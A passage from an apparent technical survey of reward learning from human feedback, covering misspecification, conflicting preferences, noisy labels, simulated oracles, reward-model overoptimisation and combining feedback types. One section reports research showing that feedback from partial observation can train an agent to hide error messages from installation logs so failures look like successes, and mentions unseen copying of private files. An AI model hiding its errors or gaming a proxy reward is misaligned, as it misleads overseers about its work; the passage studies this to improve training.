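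*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) measures the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0, when they rank all policies identically, to 1, when they rank them in opposite orders. Any error in the discount factor or the assumed effects of actions, however small, makes it impossible to guarantee a distance below 0.5 between the inferred and true rewards. A small error in the observed behaviour can be worse, producing a distance close to 1. For example, someone whose utilities for three answers are 0.002, 0.001 and 0 gives each almost equally often, as does someone with the opposite preferences, so a tiny error in the observed frequencies can reverse the inferred order.

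The same example illustrates their criticism of Hong and colleagues, who measure error by the distance between reward parameters. The two sets of utilities in the example are numerically very close but have opposite meanings. The utilities 2, 1, 0 and 200, 100, 0 are far apart but rank the answers identically. Hong and colleagues also assume that only one reward fits the data best, which excludes the alternatives that potential shaping creates.

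The two sets of results are therefore compatible. If the possible rewards are few and behaviour depends smoothly on them, better models of people lead to better rewards. If almost any reward is possible, a slightly wrong model comes with no guarantees, though this doesn't show that large errors are common. Skalse and Abate note that restricting the possible rewards might remove some of the bad cases, as long as the true reward isn't excluded. When a chatbot's answer counts as a single step, there is no discount factor or later state to get wrong, so the results about those errors matter mainly for robots, agents and long conversations.

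### People who want different things

Standard reward models treat all labels as if they came from one person. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) studies labels that depend on "hidden context", something that affects people's answers but is missing from the data, such as who they are. Its example is Pell Grants, which the US government gives to students from low-income families. Information about these grants matters a great deal to a minority of students and very little to the rest.

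Suppose 20% of the labelers are low-income students. The table gives each group's utility for an answer with the grant information and one without it. It also gives each answer's percentile, the share of other possible answers that the group likes less.

| | Low-income students | Other students | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility with grant information | 10 | 0 | 2.0 |
| Utility without it | 0 | 1 | 0.8 |
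| Percentile with grant information | 99 | 40 | 52 |
| Percentile without it | 40 | 60 | 56 |

Including the information gives higher average utility. But the paper shows that preference learning ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how many alternatives it beats. This amounts to averaging the percentiles, so the reward model scores the answer without the information higher. Even if the grant information were worth 100 to the low-income students instead of 10, the percentile of the answer that includes it could rise only from 99 to 100 for them, and the answer without it would still score higher.

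Regression on utilities would learn the average utility, but it requires people to report their utilities on a common scale. On a five-point scale, a student who urgently needs a grant can't give it more than a 5.

Another remedy is to estimate a distribution of scores for each answer instead of a single score. Comparisons can reveal when an answer divides people. Suppose 40% of labelers rank a controversial answer above both a good answer and a poor one, 40% rank it below both, and 20% rank it in between. The controversial answer then beats the good one 40% of the time and the poor one 60% of the time. Single scores that fit these two results would imply that the good answer beats the poor one 69% of the time. If the good answer actually beats the poor one 95% of the time, single scores can't fit all three results, but a wide distribution for the controversial answer can.

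A developer could then have the model ask a question before answering, or choose an answer that nobody strongly dislikes. The spread shows that people disagree but not how much each side cares, so it wouldn't by itself reveal that the grant information is worth 10 to some students rather than 100.

### Rewarding what looks good

People can also give misleading feedback when they see only part of what happened. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) proves that feedback based on partial observations can lead a language model towards deceptive behaviour and towards "overjustifying", which means accepting a worse result to make a better impression.

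For example, an AI agent might install software for a person who sees only the log. The installation succeeds 60% of the time, with a utility of 1 for success and 0 for failure. The person knows that an error message means failure, and thinks that a log without errors means success with a probability of 90%. The agent can behave in three ways:

| Behaviour | True average utility | Average utility according to the person |
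|---|---|---|
| Writes a plain log | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| Writes a long log that proves each success | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Hides all error messages | 0.50 | 0.90 |

The long log wastes some of the person's time, which leaves them worse off by 0.05, but it removes their doubt when the installation succeeds. Hiding the error messages makes failures harder to repair, which leaves the person worse off by 0.10, but they don't notice. The plain log is best for the person but gets the lowest score, so RLHF would train the agent to hide its errors, even with more labels.

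The learner could instead model what the person saw and believed. In this example, the person rates a plain log without errors at 0.9 and a log with an error at 0. If the learner knows about the 90% belief, it can work out that

0.9 × utility of success + 0.1 × utility of failure = 0.9

and that the utility of failure is 0, so the utility of success must be 1. A policy trained on these utilities has no reason to hide errors, provided that the reward model can check whether the installation worked. A model that reads only the log would have the same blind spot as the person.

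*When Your AIs Deceive You* found in proof-of-concept experiments that explicitly modelling partial observation can improve performance, and it gives a robustness theorem for cases where the model isn't exact. The difficult part is knowing what the person believes. If the person discovered that the agent had started hiding errors, they would no longer be convinced by a log without errors, and the learner would need a new model of their beliefs. The person may also see no evidence of some events. If the agent copied private files and the log never showed it, the person's ratings of logs couldn't show how much they mind.

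### Training on mistaken labels

Random mistakes do less harm when there are many labels. If 30% of labels are flipped, A beats C in 65% of comparisons instead of 88%, and the learned gap shrinks from 2 to 0.63, but A still ranks first. With few labels, a neural network can memorise the mistakes.

Label smoothing is a simple remedy that replaces each label with a less certain one. For instance, "A is better" becomes "A is better with a probability of 95%":

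loss = −0.95 × log σ(r(winner) − r(loser)) − 0.05 × log σ(r(loser) − r(winner))

Label smoothing keeps the model from becoming too confident, but a wrong label still has almost its full effect, unlike under the allowance for random answers that Christiano and colleagues used. If the model scores the labelled winner 5 points below the loser, the gradient with respect to the score gap has a magnitude of 0.94 with label smoothing, compared with 0.99 for the ordinary loss.

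Filtering removes suspect labels. *RIME* (Cheng, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) relies on the tendency of neural networks to learn general patterns before they memorise errors, so a label that strongly contradicts the current reward model is probably wrong. The method keeps only labels that contradict the model by less than a threshold, which starts out lenient and becomes stricter. It also trains on the reverse of any label to which the model gives a probability below 0.1%. Before any labels arrive, it trains the reward model to predict a bonus for visiting unfamiliar states, so that the model doesn't start from random values.

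They compared several remedies on simulated robot tasks with 30% of the labels flipped. The first two columns of the table show total reward, and the last two show success rates.

| Remedy | Walker | Quadruped | Pressing a button | Hammering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 431 | 125 | 22% | 9% |
| Label smoothing | 425 | 117 | 28% | 4% |
| A loss that nearly ignores strongly contradictory labels | 453 | 246 | 71% | 18% |
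| Dropping the labels with the highest loss | 572 | 295 | 74% | 38% |
| RIME | 741 | 301 | 80% | 59% |

Label smoothing hardly helped, while both filtering methods did much better than no remedy. Results varied a lot between runs, so the smaller differences are uncertain. Even with filtering, more data was needed when more of the labels were wrong. On the button task, RIME succeeded almost every time with 10,000 labels when 10% were wrong. When 30% were wrong, it succeeded 39% of the time with 10,000 labels and 80% with 20,000.

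Cheng and colleagues also asked five students with no background in robotics to train a simulated robot to do backflips. Nearly 40% of their labels disagreed with a reward written by experts, but RIME learned consecutive backflips from 100 labels. Some of these disagreements may have reflected different opinions about what makes a good backflip. A filter can't distinguish a minority view from a mistake, since both contradict the model's predictions. On data like the Pell Grant comparisons, it could therefore discard the labels of the people with the most at stake.

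### Grouping similar raters

Modelling each rater separately would preserve minority views, but one person rarely provides enough labels. In *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) sort people into a few groups and learn one reward for each. Their method, PREC, alternates between assigning each person to the group whose reward model best explains their labels and retraining each group's model on its members' labels. The retraining also gives a small weight to everyone else's labels to stabilise small groups.

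Assigning someone to a group takes far less data than learning their reward from scratch. Suppose a person's labels typically have a probability of 0.7 under one group's model and 0.5 under another's. If the two groups start out equally likely, then after ten labels the first is about 29 times as likely as the second.

Thirty simulated users each labeled 50 to 100 clips of robots as good or bad. The users all differed in how much weight they gave three qualities, such as stability and energy efficiency. When PREC sorted the users into five groups, the groups had an average separation score of 0.54, where 1 is perfect. Training a separate model for each user and then grouping the models scored only 0.12, because the individual models were too inaccurate.

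Kim and colleagues then trained one policy per group. With accurate labels, using three or five groups gave higher average utility on all four robot tasks than using a single shared reward or modelling each user separately. It also gave higher utility to the worst-off 30% of users. These advantages largely persisted when the researchers corrupted 16% or 28% of the labels. The small weight on other groups' labels mattered most for the worst-off users on one walking task, where it raised their average utility from 0.36 to 0.48. On another task, it raised their average utility only from 0.565 to 0.574.

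Developers have to choose the number of groups in advance, and a minority too small to get its own group still has its preferences averaged with other people's. The simulated users had fixed preferences that depended on just three qualities, so real people may not fall into groups as neatly.

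## Simulated oracles

In many of the experiments described so far, a program gave the feedback. Researchers can't observe a person's utility, so when a policy trained on human labels behaves badly, they can't easily tell how far its reward model was from that utility. If a program produces the labels from a reward function the researchers chose, they can measure the reward model's error directly. Programs also answer immediately and cost little, so researchers can repeat an experiment with different amounts of data and different rates of labeling error.

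A simulated oracle can calculate its answers from a hand-written reward function, take them from a large reward model, or get them by prompting a language model to judge. Each option makes different assumptions about how the person it replaces would answer.

### Scripted teachers

A scripted teacher can be used in tasks that already have a reward function, such as making a simulated robot walk. The learner has no access to this function. It sends the teacher pairs of behavior segments, and the teacher picks the segment with the higher total true reward. After training, researchers measure how much true reward the policy earns.

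People are less consistent than this, so Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, a benchmark for learning from preferences, built a teacher that can depart from perfection in five ways. Given two segments with returns R₁ and R₂, it goes through these steps:

1. **Skipping:** if both returns are below a threshold δ_skip, it gives no label, as a person might when neither clip shows anything useful.
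2. **Ties:** if |R₁ − R₂| is below δ_equal, it labels the segments as equally good.
3. **Myopia:** otherwise, it recalculates each return as Σ γ^(H−t) × r(sₜ, aₜ), where H is the number of steps, so that later steps count for more.
4. **Random choice:** it picks the first segment with probability σ(β × difference between the recalculated returns).
5. **Mistakes:** it reverses its choice with probability ε.

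The perfect teacher has β = ∞, γ = 1 and all other settings at zero. Lee and colleagues changed one setting at a time and tested two algorithms on four robot tasks. One was an updated version of the method from Christiano and colleagues. The other, PEBBLE, explores before it receives any labels and recalculates the rewards for old experience so it can reuse that experience.

| Departure | Setting | Result |
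|---|---|---|
| Random choice | β = 1 | Often poor |
| Mistakes | ε = 0.1 | Often poor |
| Skipping | Threshold at 10% of the policy's average return for a segment | Fairly good, and better than perfect labels on the hard Quadruped task |
| Ties | The same threshold, applied to the difference | Fairly good, and better than perfect labels on Quadruped |
| Myopia | γ = 0.9 | Plotted without a stated conclusion |

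For example, if the current policy averages a return of 20 per segment, the teacher skips pairs in which both returns are below 2 and declares a tie when the returns differ by less than 2. With γ = 0.9, the last ten steps of a 50-step segment get 65% of the weight.

Ties may have helped because a perfect teacher gives the same label whether two segments differ in reward by 0.01 or by 10. The loss then pushes their scores apart even when the segments are almost equally good.

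The result for random choice is more surprising. Both algorithms did better with the perfect teacher, even though they assume the Bradley-Terry rule, which the teacher with β = 1 follows exactly and the perfect teacher doesn't. When labels are limited, wrong answers can evidently hurt learning more than a correct model of the teacher helps it.

β = 1 also doesn't stand for a fixed amount of noise, because only the product of β and the reward matters. If the designer had multiplied every reward by ten, this teacher would make far fewer mistakes.

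### Gold reward models

Because no formula gives the quality of a chatbot's answer, researchers can take a large reward model trained on human labels and treat its scores as the true utility. This gold model then labels the data used to train a smaller reward model, called the proxy.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) used this design to study what happens when a policy optimises a learned reward too hard. The gold model was the 6-billion-parameter reward model from Ouyang and colleagues. In each pair of answers, the one it scored higher was always labelled as preferred. The researchers produced 100,000 labels this way, kept a tenth for testing, and trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on the rest. They then optimised against each proxy, either by reinforcement learning or by sampling n answers and keeping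 the one that the proxy scored highest, and used the gold model to score the results.

The gold score first rose and then fell, although the proxy score kept rising. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, these formulas fit the gold score:

best of n: gold score = d × (a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (a − b × log d)

The constants a and b depend on the proxy. If a = 1 and b = 0.2, the gold score under best-of-n sampling peaks at 1.25 when d = 2.5 and falls back to 0 when d = 5. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to 60,000. To measure the same curve with people, they would have needed new human judgments at every point.

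Larger proxies and more labels led to higher gold scores, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. The penalty for drifting from the starting policy acted only like stopping training early and didn't raise the gold score at any given distance from that policy. Gao, Schulman and Hilton warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, asked how the best achievable gold score depends on the number of comparisons, M. In their mathematical model, the gain over the starting policy grows roughly as

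√min(log M, K)

where K is the KL divergence that the policy may use. More labels therefore help very slowly. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √log M by only 40%.

They tested this with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters from a different model family. In one version, the response with the higher gold score always won, and in the other, they sampled each label from the Bradley-Terry model. The two versions differed on 33.6% of the labels, but the trend was similar. For the smallest proxy and best-of-n sampling, the predicted curve explained 99% of the variation without noise and 95% with it. With noise, a curve based on log M fit that proxy just as well, so the evidence for slow growth is stronger than the evidence for the square root.

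*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute et al., 2026) uses a simulator built on Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback. For each prompt, a 9-billion-parameter policy writes two answers. The simulator scores both and samples its choice from the Bradley-Terry model, which the learner's reward model also assumes. To evaluate a policy, the researchers compute the probability that the simulator prefers that policy's answer to the original policy's, averaged over 1,000 new prompts.

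The algorithm of Asghari and colleagues updates the reward model and the policy after every batch and queries the simulator on pairs about which the reward model is uncertain. With fewer than 20,000 choices, it matched standard RLHF with 200,000. Asghari and colleagues argue that the result is likely to hold for people too, because the simulator is much larger than the policies, which makes its choices too complex for the learner to represent exactly.

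### Language models as labelers

Another way to get labels is to ask a language model which of two answers is better. *AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li et al., 2023) found that GPT-4 agreed with human annotators 65% of the time, about as often as the annotators agreed with each other (66%). A thousand labels cost $6, about a fiftieth of the price of human ones.

GPT-4 with a single prompt was a poor substitute for human annotators in training. Its labels varied too little, and experiments with it gave qualitatively different results from those with human labels, especially about over-optimisation. Dubois and colleagues therefore created 13 simulated annotators from different models and prompts, and reversed 25% of the labels at random. These reversals would cut an agreement rate of 65% to 57.5%. Adding noise can thus make a simulator better at reproducing the results of training on human labels, even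 though it predicts individual labels less accurately.

They then ran the same training methods with simulated feedback and with human feedback. The two resulting rankings had a correlation of 0.98, or 0.94 after excluding models that neither pipeline had trained. This is unusually direct evidence that a simulator can identify the better method, though it comes from 7-billion-parameter models on simple instructions.

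*TaP* (2025) measured how often people and newer models agreed on 300 pairs of answers. Two people agreed nearly 80% of the time. A person and a model agreed about as often or more, up to 90%, and two models agreed more than 90% of the time.

Models that always gave the majority's answer would produce much the same pattern. Suppose 89% of people choose the majority's answer on every pair. Two people then agree 80% of the time, a person and such a model agree 89% of the time, and two such models always agree. High agreement with people therefore doesn't show that a model reproduces their disagreements. Collecting labels from several models won't necessarily reproduce those disagreements either, since the models mostly agree with each other.

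*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi et al., 2026) found that inconsistent answers in two RLHF datasets leaned in a particular direction, so human disagreement isn't all random noise. Removing the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority's verdict on whether something was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. Reversing a simulator's labels at random doesn't imitate these errors. The finding also makes agreement with human labels a less certain measure of a simulator's quality.

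Some simulators combine a language model with the choice rule. In *DxHF* (2025), a language model scores the helpfulness of each text from 0 to 1, and the simulated annotator then chooses based on these scores with an adjustable β. Because scores differ by at most 1, an annotator with β = 1 chooses a text scored 1 over a text scored 0 only 73% of the time.

### Human and scripted labels on the same clips

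Christiano and colleagues had already found that human labels were sometimes less useful than synthetic ones and occasionally more useful. In *Preference Transformer*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2023) compared the two more closely by having people and a scripted teacher label the same pairs of clips, and described the rate of disagreement as "quite high" on every task.

Much of the disagreement came from events that the reward function ignored. In one pair of clips, an ant-shaped robot had to reach a goal in a maze. The scripted teacher chose the clip in which the robot was closer to the goal but had flipped onto its back, while the human chose the other clip.

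Kim, Park and colleagues trained three kinds of reward model on both sets of labels. The standard model scores each step by itself and adds up the scores. The history model also takes earlier steps into account, as does their own model, Preference Transformer, which learns to give some steps more weight than others. The table shows how well policies trained with each reward model did on the original tasks.

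| Tasks | Labels | Standard model | History model | Preference Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | Scripted | 26.3 | 39.0 | 50.0 |
| Maze | Human | 20.2 | 24.3 | 49.4 |
| Walking and hopping | Scripted | 79.6 | 85.6 | 80.1 |
| Walking and hopping | Human | 62.4 | 71.0 | 83.7 |
| Robot arm | Scripted | 77.3 | 73.4 | 77.6 |
| Robot arm | Human | 72.8 | 68.7 | 74.7 |

On the walking and hopping tasks, the history model ranked first with scripted labels, but Preference Transformer did with human labels. Scores on one of the four datasets varied greatly between runs, and without that dataset, Preference Transformer ranks first with both kinds of label.

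The drop is more consistent in the other two columns, where both simpler models did worse with human labels in all three groups of tasks, by 5 to 17 points. These models assume that every step counts equally towards the total, which is how the scripted teacher judges. An experiment with only scripted labels would have overstated how well they do with human labels.

The researchers provided the human labels themselves and had written down what to look for, such as a steady landing. Other people's labels might differ more from the simulated oracle's. The policies' scores also came from the original reward functions, so a policy that learned to avoid an ugly gait did not score higher for it.

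Methods don't always perform better with scripted labels than with human ones. *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling* (An, Lee et al., 2023) compares a new method with two versions of Preference Transformer that use different reinforcement learning algorithms. One version did much worse with scripted labels than with human ones, while the other version and the new method each did about equally well with both. An and colleagues conclude that researchers shouldn't treat the two kinds of label as interchangeable.

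### When the oracle and the learner share a rule

If a program draws its labels from the Bradley-Terry model and the learner fits a Bradley-Terry model to them, the data satisfy the learner's assumptions by construction. With enough varied comparisons and a flexible enough network, the learner will therefore recover the true differences in reward. The experiment can show that the code works and how many labels the learner needs under those assumptions, but not that people's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model.

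Such an experiment can miss the effect of labelers' biases. If the simulator uses the true utilities of the usual three answers, the learner gets their order right, and more labels always appear to bring it closer to the truth. But if real labelers like C's confident tone, as in the first section, and judge C as if its utility were 1.5, a policy trained on their labels with λ = 1 gives the wrong answer 31% of the time instead of 9%, and more labels don't help.

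A gold model trained on those labelers' choices scores C at 1.5, and the experiment then treats that score as the truth. If the same model also evaluates the final policy, as in the study by Asghari and colleagues, the policy gets credit for sounding confident. Gao, Schulman and Hilton acknowledge that their experiment measures the gap between the proxy and the labels, but not between the labels and what people want.

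They also point out that reward models tend to resemble each other. Their gold model and proxies were all based on GPT-3, so the gold model may have been easier for the proxies to imitate than people would have been. Aouad and colleagues reduced this risk by taking the gold model and the proxies from different model families.

These problems usually weaken evidence of failure less than evidence of success. Over-optimisation appeared even though the gold model never contradicted itself, and human inconsistency is unlikely to remove it, although the exact point at which the gold score peaks could easily change. There are exceptions, such as one method An and colleagues tested, which failed only with scripted labels.

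A comparison between methods is more convincing if it holds under several different oracles. The slow growth that Aouad and colleagues found appeared both with and without noise, although the same gold model supplied the scores each time. The rankings in AlpacaFarm also held with human labels, which is a harder test.

Asghari and colleagues report a tenfold saving in labels. The comparison is fair within their simulator, which labelled the data for both algorithms, but the saving could be smaller with human labellers. The simulator's error rate depends only on the difference between two scores, whereas people may also make more mistakes on pairs that are long or confusing, and an algorithm that looks for uncertain pairs might select many of those. Asghari and colleagues also project a thousandfold saving at a million labels, but they get this figure by extending the fitted curves well beyond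 the data.

Simulations give the least support to claims about how informative people's feedback is, because the formula used to simulate each type of feedback determines how much its labels reveal. These claims include rankings of feedback types, such as those based on the six types that Metz and colleagues simulated.

### What a simulation should report

A reader can judge a simulated result much more easily if the researchers report the following:

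- How often the labels contradict the true reward. Aouad and colleagues give this figure, which is more useful than β because β depends on the scale of the rewards.
- Results with at least one oracle that breaks the learner's assumptions, for example one that judges by regret when the learner assumes return.
- Whether the program that supplied the labels also evaluated the policy, and what a separate evaluator found.
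- Human labels for some of the same pairs, with the rates of agreement both between people and between people and the program.
- Whether the ranking of methods stays the same with human labels or human evaluation, and how much the scores vary between runs.

A human check of an automatic judge can be fairly small. In *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026), four annotators judged 250 pairs of answers for each of six comparisons between models, and they favoured the same model as the automatic judge in all six. But three of the six were against models trained on random labels, which are easy to beat. A stronger test would have focused on methods that the automatic judge rated nearly equal.

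## Combining feedback types and choosing what to ask for

With a simulated oracle, researchers can collect every type of feedback on the same task and test whether combining several types works better than using one. Combining them is appealing because each type leaves out different information. For example, a demonstration doesn't rank most other behaviour, and stopping the agent shows it what to avoid but not what to do instead. A learner that combines types needs a rule for how much weight to give each piece of feedback.

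### Multiplying likelihoods

Jeon and colleagues derive such a rule from the choice model. If the pieces of feedback c₁ to cₙ are independent given the reward, their likelihoods multiply:

P(c₁, …, cₙ | r) = P(c₁ | r) × … × P(cₙ | r)

Each factor has the choice set, grounding and β of its own type. Suppose a learner is unsure whether answers A, B and C have utilities of 2, 1 and 0 or of 0, 1 and 2. With β = 1 and the grading cutpoints from the section on ratings, three pieces of feedback have these probabilities:

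| Feedback | If the utilities are 2, 1, 0 | If they are 0, 1, 2 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks A over C | 0.88 | 0.12 | 7.4 |
| Writes A as a demonstration | 0.67 | 0.09 | 7.4 |
| Gives A the top grade | 0.62 | 0.18 | 3.4 |

The ratios multiply to 186, so a learner that starts with even odds ends up assigning a 99.5% probability to A being best. If the labeler had written B instead, the demonstration would have had a ratio of 1 and would not have changed the odds.

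Pieces of feedback are not independent given the reward if something else affects several of them. Suppose one labeler in five never checks facts and always favours C. A labeler picks C over A, and later edits A into C, which the learner treats as another comparison that C wins. A learner that assumes every labeler is careful gives a 98% probability that C is best. One that allows for careless labelers but treats the choice and the edit as independent gives 90%. One that also accounts for both coming from the same person gives only 80%. If this labeler kept favouring C, the first learner's probability that C is best would approach 100%, while the last learner would assign a growing probability to the labeler being careless.

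Jeon and colleagues illustrate how feedback types can complement each other, using the example of a robot arm that has to balance efficiency against its distance from a person and a table. They start with a hand-written reward that works in two training environments. Many other rewards produce the same behaviour there, but some bring the arm too close to the person in two test environments. After one improved trajectory and one comparison, every remaining reward gives the right behaviour in all four environments. They chose the feedback by hand, so the example shows what a good combination can do, but not how often people would provide one.

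### Three ways to pool

A weighted loss trains a single reward model on all the data:

loss = w₁ × comparison loss + w₂ × rating loss + w₃ × demonstration loss

If each term in the combined loss is a negative log-likelihood summed over all items, setting every weight to 1 is equivalent to multiplying the likelihoods. Doubling a weight is equivalent to counting each item of that type twice. For ratings trained by regression, the weight also sets the assumed noise variance. A squared error with weight w is, up to a constant, the negative log-likelihood of a Gaussian error with variance 1/(2w), so raising w from 0.5 to 2 cuts the assumed variance from 1 to 0.25.

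Developers often choose the weights by trial and error. Baur and colleagues give the example of one demonstration and 25 comparisons, for which there is no obviously right pair of weights.

One way to combine feedback types is to train a separate reward model on each type and average their scores. But each model has its own scale. Suppose a model trained on comparisons scores responses A, B and C at 2, 1 and 0, while one trained on ten-point ratings scores them at 2, 5 and 8 because the raters liked C's tone. The averages are 2, 3 and 4, which match the rating model's ranking only because its scores are more spread out. Rescaling both models to the same spread produces a three-way tie, even if the comparison model learned from a thousand labels and the rating model from three. Each model also has to extrapolate to behaviour that its type of feedback never covered, and these extrapolated scores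 enter the average too.

Joint inference keeps one set of beliefs about one reward function and updates it with every type:

posterior ∝ prior × likelihood of the comparisons × likelihood of the ratings × …

A thousand comparisons then automatically outweigh three ratings. The learner still needs a value of β for each feedback type, which represents how reliable that type is and affects how much each item counts. Developers can estimate β from calibration tasks because it describes how people behave, whereas a weight in a loss has no such meaning by itself.

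### Six types in ten environments

Metz and colleagues simulated six types of feedback in ten environments: six walking, running or swimming robots, one robot arm and three driving tasks. For each environment, they trained four expert policies and collected segments of up to 50 steps from different stages of that training. They then used the true reward and the experts to generate about 10,000 items of each type of feedback.

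| Type | What the program produced | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Rating | A score from 1 to 10, from ten equally wide ranges of return | Squared error |
| Comparison | The segment with the higher return, leaving out close pairs | Bradley-Terry |
| Demonstration | An expert's segment, preferred to random behaviour | Bradley-Terry |
| Correction | An expert's segment, preferred to the original from the same starting state | Bradley-Terry |
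| Description | The average true reward of a cluster of similar states and actions | Squared error |
| Descriptive preference | The cluster with the higher average reward | Bradley-Terry |

Demonstrations and corrections use the same expert segments and differ only in what those segments beat.

Every type of feedback could train useful policies, and some of these policies matched the experts in three environments. Descriptions and descriptive preferences generally did best, although demonstrations did better on the swimming robot. Descriptions were also the most robust when the researchers added noise. Moderate noise sometimes even improved the policies, particularly with corrections, perhaps because it kept the reward model from giving too much weight to tiny differences.

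Descriptions succeeded largely because of how the program made them. A comparison shows only which of two 50-step segments has the higher total reward, and the learner has to work out which steps were responsible. A description gives the reward for one kind of step directly, so 10,000 descriptions amount to a rough table of the true reward function. A person would have to assign a number to a set of joint angles and speeds, and Metz and colleagues acknowledge that collecting such feedback from people would be difficult.

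They also measured how closely each learned reward correlated with the true one. The correlation was high for most feedback types on the walking, running and swimming robots, and lower for demonstrations and corrections. But it poorly predicted how well the resulting policy performed. Policies came close to the experts on the humanoid robot, where the learned rewards correlated weakly with the true one, but fell well short on the four-legged "ant", where the correlation was high.

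Part of the explanation may be that uncorrelated rewards can have the same best policy, as the true reward and the advantages do for the robot that loses 1 per step until it reaches its goal. A reward model can also be accurate on most of its data but wrong in the few situations that a policy learns to exploit. A developer therefore can't choose between feedback types just by checking which reward model fits best.

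Finally, Metz and colleagues averaged the six reward models, both equally and with more weight on models with less uncertain predictions. On the running "cheetah", the average matched the best single type. On a two-legged walker, it did no better than a typical single type, and sometimes worse. Earlier trials on the cheetah suggest that this is because a bad model affects every averaged score. Corrections were the worst type in those trials, and every pair of types that excluded them did better than either type alone. Larger combinations also improved when corrections were left out, so leaving out a type can help more than adding one.

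### One reward model with four likelihoods

MAVRL, the method from Baur and colleagues, approximates joint inference with neural networks. It handles comparisons, demonstrations, ratings and stops, and repeats these steps:

1. A reward network takes each state and action in a batch and outputs a mean and a variance for its reward.
2. The algorithm draws a random reward from each of these distributions, and a second network estimates the Q-values.
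3. The algorithm computes a separate loss for each type. Ratings use the ordered logit model and stops use the hazard model, for instance.
4. It adds up these losses, with one penalty for moving away from the prior and another for inconsistency between rewards and Q-values, and updates both networks.

The variance shows where the feedback leaves the reward uncertain. Adding a new type of feedback only requires defining a likelihood for it, and the rest of the algorithm stays the same.

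MAVRL has no hand-set weights between feedback types, but it weights them implicitly because it averages the log-likelihood within each type before adding the types together. In the gridworlds, the learner had one demonstration and 64 comparisons, so the demonstration counted as much as all the comparisons combined. Multiplying the likelihoods of all 65 items would have given the demonstration far less influence.

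The table shows how well policies trained on the learned rewards performed. Random behaviour scores 0, and a policy trained on the true reward scores 100. The last column averages separately trained reward models.

| Task | Comparisons | Demonstrations | Ratings | Stops | All four | Averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cliff | 59 | 80 | 41 | 84 | 100 | 55 |
| Sparse | 80 | 95 | 59 | 90 | 100 | 94 |
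| Trap | 78 | 47 | 60 | 46 | 95 | 47 |
| Acrobot | 74 | 100 | 99 | 100 | 98 | – |
| CartPole | 92 | 97 | 100 | 97 | 100 | – |
| Lunar Lander | 48 | 116 | 57 | 69 | 94 | 60 |

Joint inference beat averaging by 34 to 48 points on Cliff, Trap and Lunar Lander. Its 6-point lead on Sparse is small enough to be chance. Averaging even did worse than the best single feedback type on all four tasks where the researchers tried it.

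The learner that used all four types had an unfair advantage, though, because it got more data. In the gridworlds it had 64 comparisons, 64 ratings, 256 stop records and a demonstration, while each single-type learner had only one of these kinds of data.

### The same budget for every combination

Baur and colleagues therefore ran a second test with a fixed number of items, 256 for Lunar Lander and 64 for the other tasks. An automatic search decided how to divide the budget between the types. On the gridworlds, most of the advantage disappeared:

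| Gridworld | Best single type | All four | Best pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cliff | 62 (ratings) | 62 | 99 (demonstrations and ratings) |
| Sparse | 70 (comparisons) | 53 | 88 (demonstrations and ratings) |
| Trap | 75 (comparisons) | 46 | 76 (comparisons and ratings) |

Splitting 64 items among four feedback types left too little of the most useful type. Some pairs of types still did very well, but choosing the best of six pairs after seeing the results overstates how well that pair works. The scores also vary a lot. The same number of comparisons led to a score of 80 on Sparse in the first test and 70 in the second. On Acrobot and CartPole, nearly everything scored close to 100. On Lunar Lander, all four types together scored 112, compared with 116 for demonstrations alone.

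Combining several types of feedback can also protect the learner when one type is unreliable. The researchers corrupted one type at a time without adjusting the learner to account for it. For example, they simulated people who gave demonstrations almost at random, while the learner treated their demonstrations as nearly perfect.

| Corrupted type | Cliff: alone | Cliff: all four | Sparse: alone | Sparse: all four | Trap: alone | Trap: all four |
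|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 47 | 90 | 20 | 90 | 43 | 92 |
| Demonstrations | 15 | 38 | 10 | 50 | 43 | 73 |
| Ratings | 30 | 100 | 30 | 100 | 36 | 100 |
| Stops | 29 | 100 | 20 | 90 | 46 | 100 |
| All of them | – | 43 | – | 50 | – | 54 |

Good feedback of other types made up for bad comparisons, ratings or stops, but not for bad demonstrations. On Cliff and Sparse, corrupting the demonstrations did about as much damage as corrupting everything. One likely reason is that 64 random comparisons mostly cancel each other out, while a single random demonstration consistently favours one wrong path. MAVRL's equal weighting of feedback types and the learner's assumption that demonstrators hardly ever make mistakes would both make this worse.

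Apart from the deliberate corruption, the simulated people gave feedback according to the likelihoods the learner assumed. This favours joint inference, which depends on those likelihoods more than averaging does. Nobody has shown that its advantage over averaging is as large with feedback from real people.

### How much a question should reveal

If a combination of types works only when it includes the right ones, the learner should choose carefully what to ask for. Jeon and colleagues propose asking for the feedback with the highest expected information gain:

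expected gain = Σ P(r) × P(c | r) × log₂ [P(c | r) / P(c)]

The sum runs over every reward r the learner considers possible and every response c the person could give. P(c) is the probability the learner gives to response c, averaged over those rewards. The gain is in bits, and one bit is enough to decide between two equally likely possibilities.

Suppose β = 1 and a learner gives even odds to the utilities of A, B and C being 2, 1 and 0 or 0, 1 and 2. Comparing A with C has an expected gain of 0.47 bits, less than a full bit because the person picks the worse answer 12% of the time. Comparing A with B gains only 0.16 bits because people pick the worse answer more often. A demonstration gains 0.36 bits. It is as informative as comparing A with C if the person writes A or C, but 24% of the time they write B, which is equally likely under both sets of utilities.

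Now suppose the three answers' utilities could be 2, 1, 0; 0, 2, 1; or 1, 0, 2. A different answer is best in each case.

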